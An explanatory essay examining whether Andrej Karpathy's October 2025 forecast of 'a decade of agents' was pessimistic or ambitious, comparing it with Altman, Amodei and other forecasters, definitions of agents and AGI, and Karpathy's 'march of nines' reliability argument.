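# Was "a decade of agents" a pessimistic or an ambitious forecast?

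## What Karpathy said in October 2025, and what he was answering

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and founding member of OpenAI, appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 17 October 2025, in the episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Several leading figures in the AI industry had declared 2025 "the year of agents", when AI systems would begin to do office work largely by themselves. Karpathy told Patel that "the decade of agents" was more accurate. He thought the remaining problems were solvable but difficult, and would take about ten years to work through.

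People immediately disagreed about whether the forecast was slow or fast. Eva Roytburg's Fortune article *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (2025) presented it as a sobering verdict on the industry's progress. Karpathy replied that ten years should count as very quick. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the newsletter writer thezvi described Karpathy's expectations as "relatively long (still remarkably short!)".

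Whether a forecast seems slow or fast depends on what the listener already expected, and Karpathy's listeners expected very different things. His forecast was eight years later than that of someone who had expected human-level AI in 2027, but 25 years earlier than that of someone who had expected it in 2060. Listeners also disagreed about whether an "agent" was a useful tool or a substitute for a worker, so some of them were not judging the same forecast.

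### Some terms

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in a passage by training on a very large body of text. Large language models (LLMs) underlie ChatGPT and Anthropic's rival product, Claude.

An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps to complete a task. For example, it can open a spreadsheet, fix it and check the result, rather than just telling you how to fix it as a chatbot would. Fortune (2025), in an earlier article on the interview, noted that the term has no single definition and that companies were using agents for tasks such as customer service and IT support requests. Karpathy meant something more capable, an agent you would hire in place of an employee or an intern.

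Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, in the definition Karpathy uses, a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better.

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated capability will arrive. Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years and summarise it by the median, the date by which they give a 50% chance of arrival. Eli Lifland is one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which coding agents speed up AI research enough to set off a runaway advance as early as 2027. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), Lifland's median in June 2025 was roughly 2032, but he still gave AGI a 15–20% chance of arriving by 2027. Karpathy gave only a single number, a decade, so anyone who compares it with other people's medians has to assume he meant a 50% date.

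### Who was speaking

Karpathy earned his doctorate at Stanford under Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision. He developed and taught the university's first deep learning course, which grew from 150 students to 750 in two years. He joined OpenAI at its founding, then moved in 2017 to Tesla, where he spent five years leading the computer-vision team behind Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. Geo News' *Who is Andrej Karpathy?* quotes an email, made public in a court case, in which Elon Musk, who had hired him for Tesla, called him "arguably the #2 guy in the world in computer vision". Musk ranked Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, first. Karpathy also coined "vibe coding", the phrase for writing software by describing what you want in ordinary words.

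Mint's *Anthropic hires OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy to build next-generation Claude AI models* reports that Karpathy returned to OpenAI in February 2023, left again a year later, and started Eureka Labs, a company that meant to combine good teaching with AI tutors. So when he gave the interview, he had worked inside a leading laboratory but no longer worked for one. The newsletter Understanding AI called him "something of an elder statesman" and reported his belief that the need to raise money had pushed AI leaders into making unrealistic promises. As the head of an education startup, he had less need to make such promises himself. He had also spent five years working on self-driving, and part of the interview is about why that technology took so long.

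Karpathy's standing as an engineer explains why people listened to him, but it is not a forecasting record, so it is not evidence of how much weight his numerical forecasts deserve.

In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. La Nación's profile of him, *Del Rubik al cerebro ampliado con la IA*, still places him there. His October 2025 remarks had seemed to contradict predictions by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others.

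### The predictions he was answering

Karpathy told Patel that he was not sure who first used the phrase "the year of agents". thezvi names Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, as one of several people who had said it. Roytburg attributes the phrase to Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia.

Other forecasts at the time went much further than the slogan, and Roytburg cited three alongside Karpathy's. Amodei had said that AI systems would be "better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI to surpass the intelligence of any human in any specialty by 2030. Musk had predicted AGI for 2025 or 2026. Roytburg reported all three secondhand and indicated when the person had spoken only for Amodei ("recently"), so they are better evidence of what the industry was hearing than of what each man would have endorsed.

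In *The Intelligence Age*, a blog post of 23 September 2024, Altman wrote that it was "possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days", adding that it might take longer. Superintelligence here means AI well beyond human ability. Three thousand days is a little over eight years. The podcast host John Coogan, whose comment thezvi reprints, took the phrase to mean a decade, and thezvi read it the same way. On that reading, Altman had already given a timeline similar to Karpathy's ten years, for a more powerful system, and had presented it as exciting news.

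Karpathy's slogan therefore conflicted with different kinds of claims. Huang and Brockman were talking about a type of product coming into use, while Musk was talking about AGI and Altman about something beyond it. Someone could agree that 2025 was the year of agents and still expect AGI in 2040. Because Karpathy's idea of an agent was so close to a human worker, his reply to the product slogan also came across as a reply to the AGI forecasts.

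Karpathy had said this before. The consultancy Global Advisors reproduces a post of 23 January 2025 in which he wrote that "2025-2035 is the decade of agents". The rest of the post is optimistic. He imagined people setting up whole organisations of "Operators" (Operator was an OpenAI agent that works a web browser) and giving them long-running tasks, up to running an entire company. People who took the October remarks for a loss of faith had missed that, nine months before the interview, he described the same decade as one in which astonishing things would happen.

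### The opening exchange

Patel began by asking why this would be the decade of agents and not the year. Karpathy said that the phrase was "a reaction" to the existing slogan, because "there's some over-prediction going on in the industry". He called early agents such as Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex "extremely impressive" and said he used them every day. He expected that people would be working with them for a decade, that they would get better, and that it would be wonderful.

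Up to this point the decade is a stretch of time during which agents keep improving. The next question turned it into a waiting time. What, Patel asked, would take ten years? "Actually making it work," Karpathy answered, and he brought in the comparison with an employee or intern. People do not hand such a worker's job to Claude or Codex today, he said, because the agents "just don't work". He named what they lacked:

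- enough intelligence;
- multimodal ability, which means handling images, sound and video as well as text;
- computer use, which means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does;
- continual learning, the capacity to be told something once and remember it.

The last item needs some explanation, since chatbots do remember what you typed a minute ago. According to Karpathy, a model holds information in two ways. Its training data leaves only "a hazy recollection", because training compresses trillions of words into a far smaller set of numbers. The current conversation is directly available to it, like a person's working memory. But the model has no ordinary way to turn what is in the conversation into lasting knowledge. In thezvi's summary, Karpathy suggested that sleep does something like this for humans and that current models have no natural counterpart.

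thezvi disputes this diagnosis. He thinks that, especially outside coding, missing context and a few awkward tasks were holding agents back more than a lack of intelligence, and that much of this looked quickly solvable if somebody put in the work. He also doubts that continual learning is such a separate problem, since in principle you can put everything the model needs into the conversation. If he is right about that, the list of problems is shorter than it looks, and a decade seems much too long to solve them.

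Patel asked why Karpathy had chosen ten years. Patel could see that continual learning was missing, but he had no idea whether it should take 5, 10 or 50 years. Karpathy said the number came from his own intuition, after about 15 years of watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. He thought the problems were tractable but difficult, and said "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

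Karpathy gave no other basis for the forecast. He did not estimate how long each missing piece would take or draw a trend line. The obvious trend to use would have been the chart from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, but according to thezvi, Karpathy was tempted to reject the whole exercise.

Karpathy also described the history behind this feeling. Around 2013, researchers began training neural networks to play Atari games, hoping that systems that act and collect rewards would lead to general intelligence. OpenAI did a lot of this work in its early years, and Karpathy now considers it a misstep. His own project there, an agent that used web pages with a keyboard and mouse, was "way too early", he said. A system that starts by pressing keys at random almost never finishes a task, so it almost never gets the reward it is supposed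 to learn from. His agent lacked the general knowledge of the world that language models later learned from text, which is why the computer-using agents of 2025 are built on those models. He said people had kept trying "to get the full thing too early", and that perhaps some parts were still missing.

This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says the last step is a year away, but a much weaker reason for choosing ten years over five or twenty. thezvi draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same story. He argues that efforts fail before the groundwork exists, but that capabilities tend to arrive quickly once it does. He also questions the 15 years of disappointed predictions. Somebody was always promising AGI in three years, and it did not come, but progress since about 2018 has been much faster than people in general expected. Elsewhere in the interview, Karpathy relied on the idea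 that AI would keep changing at about its past rate. To thezvi it seems "rather crazy" to expect 2025–2035 to resemble 2015–2025, with so much more investment and with AI already helping to build AI. I think this is a strong objection to assuming a constant pace, but it doesn't establish a date either.

Karpathy's October assessment of programming agents became dated within weeks. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, Karpathy wrote that he had done about 80% of his coding by hand and 20% with agents in November 2025, and that the proportions had swapped by December. In February 2026, according to La Nación, he let an agent work unsupervised for two days on a project of his own, and it ran more than 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements. The podcast host Rob Wiblin calls this a complete reversal of Karpathy's view, which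 is close to true for programming. But Karpathy already found agents impressive at programming in October, and his test in the interview was whether you would hire one. Wiblin himself still sees models struggling with complex, real-world tasks.

### The follow-up post

Karpathy returned to the subject on X. FutureSearch dates the post 18 October 2025, the day after the interview. At least one later retelling dates it 21 October and treats it as his answer to the press. If the earlier date is right, he wrote it before Fortune's two articles came out on 20 and 21 October, and was responding to the first reactions online.

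In the post he called his timelines "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with what one would hear at an AI house party in San Francisco or read in one's Twitter feed, but "still quite optimistic" compared with "a rising tide of AI deniers and skeptics". He added that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI", meaning one that expects a lot from AI soon. With that sentence he also accepted that his decade was a forecast about AGI, though in the opening exchange he had applied it only to agents.

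If Karpathy's ten years is five to ten times as long as the partygoers' forecast, they expect AGI in one to two years, a calculation thezvi told his readers to do. That matches Musk's forecast, and Amodei's too if his "better than almost all humans" counts as AGI. Roytburg described the comparison as one with "many public predictions", which is looser than what Karpathy wrote. Altman's 2030, the best-known public date, was about five years away, so Karpathy's forecast was only twice as long.

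## "Bearish" compared with what?

The word "bearish" comes from the stock market, where a bear expects prices to fall. In discussions of AI it has picked up two more meanings, and people slide between them. Someone who makes a bearish forecast may be predicting that:

- AGI will arrive late, many decades from now;
- AGI will arrive later than the audience expected;
- the price of something, usually shares in AI companies, will fall.

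Three made-up forecasters, all speaking in October 2025, show that a forecast can be late, later than its audience expected, or bearish about shares without being either of the others. Anna expects AGI in 2075 and tells a room of people who think it will never happen. Her date is late but earlier than they expected, and she owns chip shares because she thinks ordinary software will sell plenty of chips. Ben tells a room that expects AGI in 2027 that it will take until 2030. That disappoints the room, but five years away is not late, and he is buying shares because he thinks other investors expect AGI in 2040. Chloe expects AGI in 2028, as all her friends do, which is the earliest date of the three. She is the only bear in the stockbroker's sense, and is selling her AI shares because she thinks competition will pass the profits on to customers.

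Forecasters often use "bearish" without referring to prices. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a conversation between two members of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, one speaker calls himself and his colleague Ege Erdil "the bull case and the bearish case", meaning only that Erdil expects things to go more slowly. In *AI: Waiting for AI 'God-like' AGI*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh deliberately distinguishes the two meanings. He is enthusiastic about AI in the long term, thinks near-term expectations of AGI may be premature, and warns readers not to confuse the technology's progress with the financial ups and downs.

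Karpathy acknowledged that his decade was later than people at San Francisco parties expected, but he denied that it was late. He made no forecast about prices. According to thezvi, he worried on the podcast that the industry might be building too much computing capacity, though he wasn't sure, and said he was bullish on the technology. So he was bearish about timing compared with those expectations, but not in the financial sense of Roytburg's headline, which asked whether he had popped the AI bubble.

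### Five to ten times as pessimistic as whom?

Taken literally, Karpathy's "5-10X" means that the people at the party expected AGI in one to two years, between October 2026 and October 2027.

"Those house parties must be crazy," thezvi replied. He put expectations in his own circle at 4 to 10 years, and thought even the people around *AI 2027* had pushed theirs back to 2029 or so. Karpathy's ten years is 1 to 2.5 times as long as his circle's timelines. FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz quotes a July 2025 post by a forecaster whose median for AI that could automate more than 95% of remote jobs had just moved from about three years to about four. Even that timeline, short by most standards, is at least twice as long as the house parties'.

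The multiplier therefore measures how far Karpathy is from an extreme group. He probably meant it loosely, since he wrote "about" and gave a range whose top is double its bottom.

Part of the gap may also come from people meaning different things when they name a year. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), using a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and he leaves a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Counting from 2026, Karpathy's ten years is five times as long as the wait until Kokotajlo's most likely year and 2.5 times as long as the wait until his median. Someone at a party who says "2027" may be naming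 the year they find most likely, or the earliest year they take seriously, while Karpathy's "about a decade" sounds like the middle of his range.

### Altman's few thousand days

Sam Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* makes a good comparison because its date is so close to Karpathy's. Counting from its publication in September 2024, 3,000 days end in December 2032, and ten years, or about 3,650 days, end in September 2034. Karpathy spoke thirteen months after Altman's essay, so his ten years end in October 2035, about 4,000 days after it. That still fits Altman's phrase "a few thousand days", which could cover a much wider range, since 2,000 days end in March 2030 and 5,000 in 2038.

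The press treated Altman's date as soon. Fox Business ran the headline *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think*. In Fortune, Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, wrote that AI could become smarter than humans sooner than many people expected. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, called a few thousand days "the blink of an eye in technology time" in an October 2024 opinion piece. He noted that about two thousand days had passed since OpenAI introduced GPT-1, its first large language model.

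Some of the excitement came from bad arithmetic. A report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Anticipates Superintelligence In 'a Few Thousand Days'* (2024) turned a thousand days into 2.7 years and called this much sooner than the five years most experts gave. But Altman wrote "a few thousand", and three thousand days is about eight years, so his forecast was more cautious than the one the report attributed to experts.

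Thirteen months later a similar date came across as a retreat. TBPN Digest's *Karpathy says AGI is a decade away* (2025), which summarises John Coogan's technology show, contrasts investors who cheered Altman with traders who panicked at Karpathy. The summary is weak evidence about investors, because it gives no figures for the cheering, reports that share prices barely moved after Karpathy's interview, and treats Coogan's joke about buying food and guns as panic. It is better evidence of the mood among people who talk about AI online. thezvi noticed the same change there, and found it crazy that opinion could shift so far when all that had happened was that people now called similar forecasts long timelines instead of short ones.

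One possible explanation is that Altman was forecasting superintelligence and Karpathy only AGI. If Altman expected superintelligence within about ten years, he presumably expected AGI sooner, so his forecast was more bullish than Karpathy's even if the dates were identical. How much more bullish depends on how long you think it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence, and someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly would say not long. But this doesn't seem to have driven the reaction. Coogan, who described the "whiplash" in the tech community, treated the two dates as matching and didn't mention the difference between AGI and superintelligence.

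The wording differed too. Altman called his date only "possible", which someone who thinks there is a 15% chance of superintelligence by 2033 could also say. Karpathy said the work would take about a decade, a much firmer claim. Listeners who paid attention to the hedging would have found Altman's forecast the less exciting of the two. Fox Business printed Altman's whole sentence but left the hedge out of its headline.

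TBPN Digest also attributes the reaction to who was speaking. In its account, a well-funded chief executive who says AGI is near attracts money, while a respected researcher who isn't raising any frightens people by describing slow progress. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* noted that OpenAI was reportedly raising $6–6.5 billion and that some people suspected Altman's essay was part of the effort. M.G. Siegler's *An AI Call to Arms* listed the funding round among several possible motives and called Altman's promises "grandiose (and vague)". Readers who discounted Altman as a salesman had an extra reason to believe Karpathy, because he seemed to be giving his honest opinion against the industry's interest.

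Who was speaking can't fully explain why the forecast sounded bearish, because Karpathy had written excitedly about nearly the same dates in a January 2025 post. In October he talked about what was missing, and he called some of the agents' code "slop". thezvi thinks Altman got the mood right ("quickly, there's no time") and that people who heard Karpathy wrongly concluded they had all the time in the world.

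Other people's promises had also changed what listeners expected. Dario Amodei gave his forecast of 2026 or 2027 in January 2025, and Ord reports that a month later he said such AI would almost certainly come no later than 2030. *AI 2027* followed in April, and companies advertised the year of agents throughout 2025. To people who had heard all this, Karpathy's 2035 sounded like a delay of five to nine years. When Altman gave his date in September 2024, listeners had heard fewer such promises, so his date was less likely to disappoint them.

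This last explanation seems the strongest, because it also explains who stayed calm. The forecasters whose numbers Schwarz and thezvi report had spent 2025 moving their dates later, and they did not treat Karpathy's forecast as a shock. Schwarz welcomed it as a "middleground take". But the tone and the speaker changed along with expectations, and two episodes are too few to say how much each contributed.

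Coogan also made a comparison with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who has long predicted a "singularity" in 2045, when machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition. Coogan said this date had always sounded like the far edge of science fiction but "now looks bearish". Karpathy's 2035 is ten years earlier. The comparison is unfair to Kurzweil, because a singularity is a much larger event than AGI, and his date for human-level AI is 2029, six years before Karpathy's. But Coogan is right that 2045 now sounds bearish. Ord's example of someone with long timelines is Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work is also 2045.

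### The same forecast in 2015, 2022 and 2025

If Karpathy had said "AGI is about ten years away" at three different times, his words and the predicted wait would have been the same each time, and only his listeners' expectations would have changed.

Had Karpathy made the same ten-year forecast in 2015, he would have been naming 2025. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that predicting human-level AI at any time in the first half of the century was then a bold claim that needed strong evidence. She points to a 2016 post that spent 8,500 words justifying a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Karpathy would have been giving about a 50% chance in half the time, and nobody would have called that bearish. His forecast would also have been wrong by the definition of AGI he uses now, although Ord mentions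 a February 2026 piece in Nature arguing that frontier systems already qualify.

A ten-year forecast from him in 2022 would have meant 2032. Ajeya Cotra's report on when transformative AI would arrive had given a median of about 2050, and in 2022 she wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that her own timelines had since become considerably shorter. People would still have called 2032 aggressive, since it was about 18 years earlier than the report's median, but many of them would have taken it seriously. Cotra observed that very short timelines had become much more common on the forum LessWrong and in parts of the machine learning community. Her 2050 median was for transformative AI, which is a higher bar than AGI on some definitions, so the true gap may be smaller.

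In 2025 Karpathy named 2035, but by then the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines had changed. Toner explains that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no sign of it in the next 30. By 2025 many people with "long" timelines were saying 10 or 20 years. A ten-year forecast would have put Karpathy among the radicals in 2015, but in 2025 it put him with the moderates or the doubters, depending on who was listening. Over a five-year period, forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus also shortened from about 50 years to about 5.

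These expectations all come from people who already spent their time thinking about AI. Under the Effective Altruism Forum's repost of Toner's essay, one reader objected that long timelines had become short only "within people the author knows about in tech circles". The reader wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". If that means 40 years, Karpathy's forecast of a decade was a quarter as long as theirs. The physicists would have found it wildly bullish, even though it was bearish at the party.

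Expert expectations also change quickly. Wiblin recorded a video explaining why so many AI experts had longer timelines than a year before, and by the time he published it, another large shift was under way.

In October 2026 Karpathy attributed the wide disagreement about AI to differences in what people have used. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports his estimates that about 6 billion people had barely touched a language model, 1 to 2 billion used free tools for things like basic research, and about 20 million used the strongest public models professionally. *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds a final group of roughly 5,000 people with access to the best systems inside the laboratories. These are rough guesses, and by then Karpathy worked in one of those laboratories, but they suggest why the physicists and the partygoers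 could both be reasoning sensibly from what they had seen.

### Does the question still have an answer?

You could object that this makes the question empty. If the same ten years is slow for one person and fast for another, the answer depends only on who is asking, and you can get whichever answer you like by choosing the comparison.

Someone with a decision to make doesn't get to choose the comparison, because the decision determines which date matters. That is rarely the date people mention in casual conversation. Ord imagines a mayor who learns that there is a 20% chance that the volcano beside the town will erupt next year. The mayor can't carry on as if it won't erupt just because the experts consider that outcome credible too.

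An investor might naturally compare the forecast with how long the assets they fund will last. TBPN Digest argues that the more than $1 trillion committed to AI infrastructure makes sense only if the technology improves dramatically within three to five years, before the data centres lose their value. If that is right, an advance that takes ten years would come too late for those data centres, even if it would have astonished people in 2015. The weakness in this argument is that data centres can earn money from AI that falls well short of AGI.

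A government should compare the date with how long it takes to get ready. Toner's list of preparations includes safety research, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build, and better security at AI companies. People who urged these steps argued that they could take years or decades. Ten years is short by that measure, but it is long enough for the people in charge to change. 2035 falls in the second US presidential term after the current one, and Ord expects that by then the leading companies and the public mood about AI could be very different. Legislators who accept Karpathy's date should start now, but write laws that do not depend on who is ahead today.

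Someone planning a career needs to know whether their work will have an effect in time. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so he reckons that a book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. A student who believes Karpathy and starts a five-year doctorate in 2025 would finish with half the decade left. Coacci (2025) addressed her article on the interview, *As workers fear for AI job cuts*, to employees worried that agents would replace them. They may welcome a later date, so "bearish" is an odd word for the forecast from their point of view.

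For some decisions, it hardly matters when AGI arrives. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most timeline updates "are not decision-relevant if you have a strong intervention", and gives the campaign to pause AI development as an example of a proposal that holds up whatever the date. That seems right for such a campaign, but not for deciding whether to take out a five-year loan or start a doctorate, where the answer can change if AGI comes in three years instead of ten.

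Even when you know which decision you're making, there may be no single date to compare the forecast against. In a comment on the forum's copy of *Broad Timelines*, a reader who agreed with many of Ord's points still thought most people should plan for short timelines. The reader argued that you can target your work better if the world resembles today's, and that effort matters more if AGI arrives early because early arrival is riskier. Someone persuaded by this could accept Karpathy's decade as the most likely outcome and still spend most of their time preparing for AGI in three years.

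## What was forecast: a useful tool, a hired worker or AGI

Whether ten years was a pessimistic or an ambitious forecast depends on what Karpathy was forecasting. On the podcast he described a worker you would hire, which falls between a useful tool and AGI. If he had meant software that can run a few programs on your behalf, his forecast would have been wrong the day he made it, because he was already using such software. Most people outside the AI industry would have found 2035 startlingly early for a machine that can do any job. People disagreed about whether the worker he described was closer to the tool or to AGI.

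### Tool, worker, AGI

Programmers argued for years about what an agent was. Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, recalls asking for definitions on Twitter and collecting 211, which Google's Gemini model sorted into 13 groups. As early as 1994, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge reported a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" was embarrassing for the field.

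Willison, a programmer, settled on one sentence: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is anything the software around the model can do for it, such as searching the web or running code. Suppose you ask an agent to fix a bug. The model outputs a command to run the program, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the error message to the conversation. The model then outputs commands to open a file, change it and run the program again, and the loop continues until the bug is gone or some limit stops it. The definition doesn't require the agent to be good at the job or to remember the user the next day. Anthropic uses almost the same definition. At its developer conference in May 2025, Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025).

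By that standard, 2025 was the year of agents. Willison had accepted the slogan the day before he heard the Karpathy interview, and he then concluded that he and Karpathy were using the word "agent" differently. He wrote that agents that learn continually and replace people were not coming in 2025, but that coding agents that run tools in a loop had already arrived. Two months after saying that agents didn't work, Karpathy used the word in Willison's sense in his own end-of-year review, which MarketNews reposted. He called Claude Code the first convincing demonstration of an LLM agent, something that "in a loopy way strings together tool use and reasoning".

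In the interview, though, the standard was an employee or an intern, and Karpathy didn't think agents met it even on a project where he found them useful as tools. His best example came from nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a simple ChatGPT clone from start to finish. He told Patel that he had written his own routine for keeping eight chips in step during training, and the coding agents kept trying to make him use the standard component that most people use. A competent contractor would need to be told about this only once. Yet he happily used agents for routine code, and for rewriting one part in Rust, a programming language he knew less well, because he had a working version to compare it with and tests to run.

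Willison's least favourite definition of agents is as replacements for staff, an idea he dismissed as science fiction in September 2025. His main objection was about accountability rather than ability. A person can take responsibility for a mistake and learn from it, whereas putting an AI agent on a performance improvement plan "makes no sense at all". OpenAI's definition, which Willison (2025) found in a press pack that October, is vaguer and describes a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user". Both a script that files your invoices overnight and an AI accountant would fit it.

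AGI is the most demanding of the three. The definition Karpathy uses dates from OpenAI's early days and originally included physical work. He said people now leave that out, which he called "a pretty major concession", but he went along with it. He guessed that work you could do from home makes up 10–20% of the economy. thezvi, with some help from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, also counted desk work inside mixed jobs and arrived at about 75% of economic value. Both figures are rough guesses, and they imply very different limits on how much of the economy's work an AGI without a body could do.

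Older definitions of AGI did not exclude physical work. A 1997 definition, quoted in METR's *AGI*, covers systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

### From agents to AGI

Karpathy never gives a date for AGI in the nearly two-and-a-half-hour interview. His decade is the time needed to work through the problems with agents. He comes closest to giving a date when Patel suggests that agents' weakness on unfamiliar code makes a sudden AI-driven explosion in AI research less likely. Karpathy agrees that this is "why my timelines are a bit longer", but doesn't say what the timelines are for. Later he says he doesn't expect the sudden arrival of a "fully general human in a box". He expects AI to do some things, fail at others and spread gradually, which leaves no obvious date to predict.

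Patel nevertheless called the episode "AGI is still a decade away". On the programmers' forum Hacker News, a thread about the interview, *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents* (2025), kept Karpathy's word "agents".

Patel's title fits the interview's description of true AGI as "actual replacement of a human in a server", which is very close to Karpathy's hired worker. Altman has defined AGI similarly, as the equivalent of "a median human that you could hire as a co-worker", quoted in Miessler's *Why We'll Have AGI by 2025-2028*. Anyone who uses one of these definitions can turn "ten years to an agent worth hiring" into "ten years to AGI" without seeing a difference.

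Being the best candidate for one job is much easier than being the best candidate for all of them. A bookkeeping agent that you would choose over any human bookkeeper passes the employee test, even if it can't teach a class or plan a wedding. In his follow-up post, Karpathy moved from the intern to an entity you would prefer to hire for "an arbitrary job in the world", and he called ten years a bullish timeline for AGI.

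This fits thezvi's guess from the podcast that perhaps Karpathy wouldn't count an AI as an agent until it was more or less AGI. A decade seemed "like an eternity" to thezvi if the goal was agents that work, and slow "but less crazy" if it was full AGI. He thought 2026 might be the proper year of the agent, when people would start to get a lot of value from agents on many kinds of task, with a much bigger impact in 2027 and again in 2028.

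thezvi is reasoning from charity: if one reading makes a clever person's number look silly, try another reading. That only works if he is right about how quickly ordinary agents will improve. Karpathy had separate reasons, which he explained much later in the interview, for thinking that even an employable agent could take ten years. The follow-up post is better evidence than the inference, but it only shows what Karpathy was prepared to defend once people had started arguing. When he said "an employee or an intern", he may not have had anything so definite in mind.

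How bold his forecast was depends heavily on which he meant. If the first employable intern is ten years away, a worker who can do any job must come later, perhaps by decades. But if the worker who can do any job is ten years away, agents that can do easier jobs should arrive well before 2035.

### Systems instead of models

In *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, Daniel Miessler (2025), who writes about security and AI, accepts everything Karpathy says about the limits of language models but thinks he is concentrating on the wrong thing. Miessler argues that employers will buy systems rather than bare models. A system adds software that controls what the model reads, coordinates its steps and stores instructions for particular tasks. Where a model can't take in all of a company's documents, he expects somebody to build a system that can. His example is Claude Code, which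 he reckoned was about five times as good at helping programmers as the underlying models when it launched. It had since improved many times over, mostly, he thought, because of engineering around the models.

Miessler defines AGI as a system that can replace a knowledge worker on the average US salary. In *Functional vs. Technical AGI*, he calls this functional AGI and contrasts it with technical AGI, which can apply its learning to challenges it has never seen. He thinks the average worker sets a low bar that isn't rising, because the bottom half of knowledge workers had improved by "zero" since ChatGPT came out. So he expected AGI before 2028, even if nobody solved the problems on Karpathy's list.

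Karpathy has since made a point similar to Miessler's about systems. In his December review he suspected that the AI laboratories would produce the equivalent of a generally capable college student, and that other companies would turn teams of these students into "deployed professionals" by supplying private data, feedback and the means to act. But Karpathy's experience with nanochat fits Miessler's argument poorly. Claude Code was among the agents that kept pushing the standard component on him, so the engineering around the model didn't stop it from misunderstanding him.

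The claim about the low bar is weaker. Miessler gives no data for his "zero", and bad office workers can use ChatGPT too, so the system has to compete with a mediocre person who has a chatbot. A job can also be complicated even when people do it badly. Karpathy mentioned radiology, a job that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had predicted would disappear. Computer vision did become very good at reading the images, but the number of radiologists is growing because they also deal with patients and many other messy things.

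Miessler's test for AGI is hard to apply, and even he, having invented it, wasn't sure whether a product had met it. In November 2023 he gave a 60% chance of AGI in 2025 and a 90% chance by 2028. In *AGI Just Happened*, a post from July 2026, he wrote that Claude Tag, an Anthropic product, "might be" the moment he had been predicting. Apparently nothing in 2025 had met his definition, which is an ordinary miss for a 60% forecast, and his 2028 date is still open.

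The two men are also closer on dates than Miessler's title suggests. He wrote that if AI took only the worst half of knowledge work "in the next 5-10 years", that would still mean hundreds of millions of jobs. That could happen within Karpathy's decade. Much of their disagreement is about which event should be called AGI.

### The march of nines

Apart from the missing abilities, Karpathy's main reason for expecting a long wait comes from his five years at Tesla. He calls it the "march of nines". A system has one nine if it works 90% of the time, two at 99% and three at 99.9%. In his experience, each new nine takes as much work as the one before, although it removes far fewer failures.

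Agents need a lot of nines because they work in long chains of steps. Take a task with 20 steps, where a mistake at any step ruins the result. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of finishing correctly is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Reliability at each step | Success on a 20-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
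|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time is quite useful for a 20-step errand, but you probably wouldn't give it a 100-step one. To keep the same chance of success on a task ten times as long, it needs roughly a tenth of the error rate per step, or 99.9% accuracy instead of 99%.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody catches them. In practice, an agent in a loop can test its work and try again. If it fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, a 90% step becomes a 99% step, and its success rate on the 20-step task rises from 12% to 82% with the same model. Programmers can give agents tests to run, which is probably one reason agents got good at programming first.

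Mistakes also come in clusters. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes Karpathy's complaint in a 2026 talk that a leading model could rework a hundred-thousand-line program and then tell him to walk to the car wash. If an agent always fails at one kind of step, every task that includes that step will fail, and you can't identify those tasks from the agent's average reliability.

Karpathy thought his Tesla team had got through two or three nines in about five years, though he wasn't sure of the number. At that pace, it would take about seven to ten years to get from a demonstration that works 90% of the time to the fifth nine, the highest he mentioned. That is close to his decade, though he didn't do this calculation for Patel, and agents may need fewer nines. The pace is the weak point of the estimate, because if each nine takes a fixed amount of work, a bigger workforce or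 engineers with AI to help them should get there sooner.
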